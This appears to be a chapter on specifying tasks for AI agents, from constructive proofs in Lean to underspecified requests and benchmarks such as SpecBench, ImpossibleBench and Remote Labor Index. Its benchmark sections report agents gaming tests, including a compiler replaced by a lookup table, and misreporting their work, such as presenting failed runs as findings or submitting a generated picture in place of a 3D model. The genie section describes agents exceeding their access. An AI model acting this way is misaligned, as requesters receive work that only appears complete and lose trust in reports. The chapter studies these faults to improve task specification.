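Lean has no comparable extraction command for existence theorems, because it drops proofs when it compiles a program. This helps most users, because their programs don't have to carry proofs and they can use classical arguments without slowing anything down. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) similarly says that an inefficient proof in Rocq does little harm because nobody runs it. But if the program is extracted from the proof, a roundabout proof can make it slow.

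A requester who has a Lean existence proof can first try changing the target from "there is an n such that P(n)" to the paired type `{n : Nat // P n}`, changing `theorem` to `def`, and leaving the rest as it is. Some constructive proofs will compile unchanged, as did the one that gave 7 as a factor of 91. Otherwise, Lean will usually report an error at a step that takes apart another existence proof or relies on the choice axiom, so the solver knows which steps to replace.

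Many of these steps may come from Mathlib rather than from the argument itself. *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026) had to avoid the choice axiom almost everywhere, because its subject contradicts excluded middle. It reports that a simple rule about inverses brought in the axiom even for rational numbers. Mathlib's proof used classical logic to distinguish zero from non-zero numbers, although a program can do this for rational numbers. Lean's automatic proofs that a function terminates also introduced the axiom in some cases, and people had to write those proofs by hand.

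This problem arose even in formalising the Gelfond-Schneider theorem, which settles the irrational-power example. *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem's proof is constructive and that the original plan was to formalise it constructively. But the project also aimed to contribute to Mathlib, which uses excluded middle and choice extensively.

Mendoza Smith, in *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, sorted 471,260 definitions and theorems in Mathlib by whether they depend on the axiom of choice, directly or through other results. The proofs closest to the axiom used clearly different steps from constructive proofs, but this difference had disappeared by nine levels of dependency away. This suggests that many theorems that depend on choice have essentially constructive proofs of their own, and that repairing a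 few basic results could remove that dependence. The measurements don't prove this for any particular theorem.

### Asking a language model for a more constructive proof

A language model can also look for a new proof that supplies what the old one lacked. Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025), in *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, tried this with a theorem about certain random quantities with mean 0 and variance 1: if the average of their fourth powers approaches 3, their distribution approaches the normal distribution. The theorem gave no rate of convergence, so they asked GPT-5 for one and suggested a method that often provides such rates.

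The resulting theorem states that the probability of any event differs from its value under the normal distribution by at most √(6κ), where κ is the average fourth power minus 3. If κ is 0.0006, for example, the difference is at most 0.06. GPT-5's first proof had the right approach but contained a wrong formula. When the mathematicians asked it to check the formula, it defended the mistake, and corrected it only after they pointed to the exact equation that was wrong. Without checking, the explicit bound would have had an invalid proof, so a requester should have the new proof checked as carefully as the old one.

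Such checks have become easier. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) argues that AI assistance has made it practical to check even very long arguments by machine. The book develops its subject constructively to get explicit rates of convergence.

In *Ablation and the Meno*, Fan and DeDeo (2026) tested more directly whether language models can prove theorems without the choice axiom. Their system, Meno, uses Anthropic's Claude models to write Lean proofs. They classified Lean's proof commands by the axioms each may introduce and found that 14% can introduce choice. Meno then proved three theorems from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* many times, with and without those commands. The table shows how many proofs they analysed.

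| Theorem | All commands available | Without commands that can introduce choice |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's paradox | 36 | 29 |
| Every set is smaller than the set of its subsets | 36 | 31 |
| The real numbers are complete | 25 | 26 |

Each proof cost between 50 cents and $3. The numbers don't include failed attempts, so they aren't success rates. Removing the commands didn't change the proofs much, and Fan and DeDeo suggest this may be partly because the proofs Meno found naturally were often constructive already.

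The first two theorems deny that something exists, so their constructive proofs contain no object to recover. The third is closer to what a requester might need, since it states that certain sequences have a limit. In all three cases, Meno wrote new proofs rather than converting a classical proof it was given. Removing commands doesn't keep the axiom out completely, because a proof can still use it through a lemma. Fan and DeDeo aimed only to make some routes to the axiom harder, so a requester who uses this approach still has to check that the object runs.

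## Requests that cannot be fully formalised

Most people who give work to an AI agent never state the task formally. Suppose a furniture maker types, "Find out whether our timber supplier can meet this order." The agent could reply "yes", meaning only that it has found out. It could also reply that the supplier can meet the order if the supplier has enough oak. Both replies are true, but the furniture maker still doesn't know whether to promise the tables to a customer.

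Much of the method for formal tasks still works here. The furniture maker can name the deliverable, the evidence to attach, the acceptance test and the budget:

> Ask the supplier whether it can deliver 400 oak table tops, each 120 by 80 cm, to our workshop by 1 March for at most £30,000. Reply "yes" with the delivery date and total price, "no" with the condition it can't meet, or "not settled" with the question that is still open. Attach the supplier's written answer. I will check that it gives the quantity, size, date and price, and then phone the person who wrote it. Reply by noon on Friday. Don't order anything, pay anything or promise to buy.

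| Addition | Useless replies that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Deliverable: one of three answers, with details | "It depends on how much oak they have" |
| Evidence: the supplier's written answer | "Yes, 27 February, £28,500", with figures the agent made up |
| Acceptance test: four figures and a phone call | An automatic email that thanks us for our interest, or a real "yes" about smaller table tops |
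| Budget: a deadline and a ban on buying | A correct answer on 2 March, or one the agent got by placing the order and waiting to see what arrived |

The supplier's written answer serves as a certificate. The option "not settled" is new, and is needed because an agent can always write a reply and may guess if its only options are "yes" and "no", whereas a solver that can't prove either side of a Lean statement has nothing to submit. An agent that answers "not settled" must also name the open question, because otherwise it could give that answer every time and do no work.

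The new wording has slightly changed the question. Whether the supplier *can* deliver depends on its stock, machines and staff between now and March, while the email shows only what somebody there has promised. The furniture maker could also ask for the delivery dates of the last three orders of this size. That would be better evidence, but even if those orders arrived on time, this one could be late. The requester therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, whereas in a formal task a proof can establish exactly the condition the requester wrote.

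One bad solution also satisfies every line of the request. The agent could get the supplier to say yes, and then to confirm it by phone, by hinting that a much larger order will follow. The furniture maker didn't forbid this because it didn't occur to them.

### Wishes that need endless clauses

This difficulty is the basis of a well-known thought experiment from 2007, which was meant to show that no short wish is safe. A device brings about whatever physically possible outcome its user describes. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

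We can keep adding clauses, but the user also cares about her injuries, her state of mind, the firefighters and the family dog, and would trade these off differently in different circumstances. By this argument, a safe wish would have to contain everything the user values. Only a device that shared all the user's judgements would be safe, and its user wouldn't need to word a wish.

A single clause, requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, replaced all the partial repairs to the sorting condition, but nobody has found a similar clause for the request "rescue my mother".

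Critics point out that today's language models usually do what people mean without being given a list of exceptions. Defenders reply that the argument was always about how much has to go into the machine's aims, not whether it could understand human wishes, since a system can know what someone wants without being motivated to provide it. This distinction matters less to the furniture maker than to someone designing a very powerful system, but both need the agent to act on things the request leaves out.

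Schneier and Raghavan hold that requests are "always underspecified", so they propose measuring how well systems fill the gaps. Their "Genie coefficient" would measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They distinguish two faults. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, delivers something that fits only the literal words. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but does damage on the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight.

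The proposed test would use realistic tasks with tempting shortcuts, including some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. It would score systems on their worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. It would also check that the system gets work done, because an agent that refuses every request or asks endless questions would otherwise get a perfect score. The proposal has no results yet, and people would still have to judge what was reasonable in each case.

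### How much a named deliverable settles

Unlike the user in the thought experiment, most requesters can check the result before anything irreversible happens. The device's user learns of the explosion too late, but the furniture maker can read the emailed reply before promising anything to a customer. If the reply is useless, they lose a few minutes and try again, so they don't have to foresee every useless reply as long as they can recognise one.

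A named deliverable therefore works well against Dionysus genies. The agent only has to settle smaller questions, such as whether an email from a sales assistant counts as the supplier's answer, rather than infer what the person wants to know. A named deliverable helps much less against golems, because the furniture maker can inspect the answer without learning how the agent got it.

When a request can't be fully formalised, limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than adding prohibitions. Schneier and Raghavan suggest running the same model with different degrees of freedom to learn which limits matter. If the furniture maker's agent has no access to the company's bank account or ordering system, it can't place a trial order, however it understands the request. But it must be able to write to the supplier, so it can always hint at a larger order. The furniture maker therefore has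 to trust its judgement or read its emails before they go out.

A precise request can also exclude useful information. The agent might learn that the supplier is about to close one of its two sawmills. A good human assistant would mention this, but none of the three permitted answers can include it. The furniture maker can add "and anything else I would want to know", but then the agent has to infer what that covers, which is the kind of inference the rewriting was meant to reduce. The addition still seems worthwhile, because the part of the reply that the decision depends on can still be checked.

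There is some evidence that AI agents do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report this result in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and the planning of research projects. The two best agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

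In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The task called for experimental findings, so this output literally satisfied it. The comparison between kinds of task doesn't isolate the effect of clear wording, because the clearly defined tasks included coding, which AI companies train their models on heavily. Newer models still have the problem. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

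### Passing the tests without doing the task

People who request software often use a set of tests to decide whether the work is done. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far such tests can mislead. They asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents received a description in English and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A second set, which the agents never saw, combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might use separate queries to combine two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test did all three in one query.

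All the models learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces couldn't share information. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be wider for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

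In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup program because it kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

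Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. They call the whole gap "reward hacking", but their inspection doesn't show that the agents were gaming the tests in most cases. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if combining features is harder than writing them one by one. Whether the cause is gaming or difficulty, the requester gets a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

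Showing the agents tests that combined features reduced the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but increased it for the compiler by 25 points. It seems better to keep some tests hidden, as long as they check only what the description requires. The furniture maker could do the same by asking the supplier, during the phone call, about a detail that the agent had no reason to prepare for.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, and told the agents to follow the description. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered expected result and 54% of those with two tests that contradicted each other.

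On a set of simpler problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when it was told to stop and report any faulty test, rather than just to follow the description. On the harder set with contradictory tests, letting it flag the task for a person lowered the rate from 54% to 9%. This supports including an answer like "not settled", although the option to flag a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

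An agent can also get credit it hasn't earned without exploiting anything. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the task required an existing one. The automatic checker still passed it. In another case, an agent passed although its answer contained facts missing from the sources it had retrieved. The furniture maker's check targets this second fault by comparing each figure in the reply with the supplier's email.

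Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that programmers wrote the tests in some coding benchmarks to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well can fail.

### Having people judge the work

People who have to use or maintain a piece of work often require more than that it pass the tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence that a change was acceptable. The agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had only one attempt, and may still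 have been capable of acceptable work, since METR thinks feedback or better instructions could fix many of the problems.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement instead of tests. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, each with the written brief, the client's files and the work that a professional delivered. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent received the brief and the files, and three people then compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if most of them thought that its work was at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

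Mazeika and colleagues first tried a list of criteria for each project. They abandoned this approach because some work met every criterion but still fell short of professional standards, especially in design. The briefs had the same gaps, but the professionals filled them using their knowledge of the trade.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of all the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, with some submissions in more than one group. A common fault was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A requester could have caught that with a one-line acceptance test, but not a drawing that looked childish.

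Agents have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise probably comes from better test conditions, since the Center for AI Safety's later tests gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. Still, agents can now often turn an ordinary, unformalised brief into work a client would accept.

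Human judgement also has limits as an acceptance test. The judges in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work had failed. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of how the study's judges would handle borderline work. Those judges also averaged only 11.4 minutes per assessment, and could have missed faults that a client would discover after a week of use.

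Using an AI system as the judge would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human one. It then accepted far too much of the newer models' work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

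The main difficulty was that a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A requester who wants a picture of the model should ask for the model file as evidence and have someone open it.

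The index also leaves out projects that require contact with the client. It therefore can't measure how well agents notice that a brief is ambiguous and ask about it, which is often the best response to an underspecified request.

### A right action for every situation

An argument from December 2025 applies constructive logic to AI alignment as a whole, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It uses the familiar difference in quantifier order. Let R(s, a) mean that a is a right action in situation s. Then compare two claims:

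- For every situation s there is an action a such that R(s, a).
- There is a policy f such that, for every situation s, R(s, f(s)).

In this argument, alignment is the step from the first claim to the second. A classical proof of the first claim gives no method for finding the right action, just as a proof that every program has a correct label gives no program that finds the labels. Restricting the situations or actions may make a policy possible, but someone has to show that the restricted problem is still the one people care about. The conclusion is that we shouldn't expect a general proof that alignment is possible, or that it is impossible, without substantial further assumptions.

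This is a good reason not to assume that a good policy is within reach just because there is always something right to do. It doesn't show that the step is hard for any particular R. If a program can list the possible actions and decide whether each one is right, the step is easy, because the policy can search for a right action as `Nat.find` searches for a number. The search might be too slow to use, and it would have to test actions without performing them, but it would face no logical obstacle. So the difficulty lies mostly in R, which the argument takes as given.

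A simpler obstacle is that the agent sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. Suppose the supplier's email reads "yes, no problem", and the agent has no other information. The right reply to the furniture maker is "yes" if the supplier can deliver and "no" if it can't. Each situation has a right reply, but an agent that sees only the email must treat both situations alike, so no policy gives the right reply in both. This problem doesn't depend on excluded middle or the axiom of choice. The agent needs more evidence, or permission to reply "not settled".

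That permission has to be part of R, and it is easy to get wrong. If "not settled" always counts as right, an agent can meet the second claim by giving that reply in every situation, which is useless. To exclude this policy, R must specify when the agent has done enough work to be allowed to give up. The furniture maker found this kind of judgement hard to put into words.

The two claims also assume that we can judge each action separately. Suppose the supplier uses an agent to decide which of two customers gets the first delivery each week. Either choice is fine in any single week, but an agent that always chooses the same customer treats the other unfairly, even though each of its actions is right by the definition. To rule this out, R would have to cover the whole history of deliveries or apply to policies instead of actions.

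The customers may not agree on R either. If the supplier fills the furniture maker's order by delaying another customer's, the furniture maker may find this acceptable, but the other customer has good reason to object.
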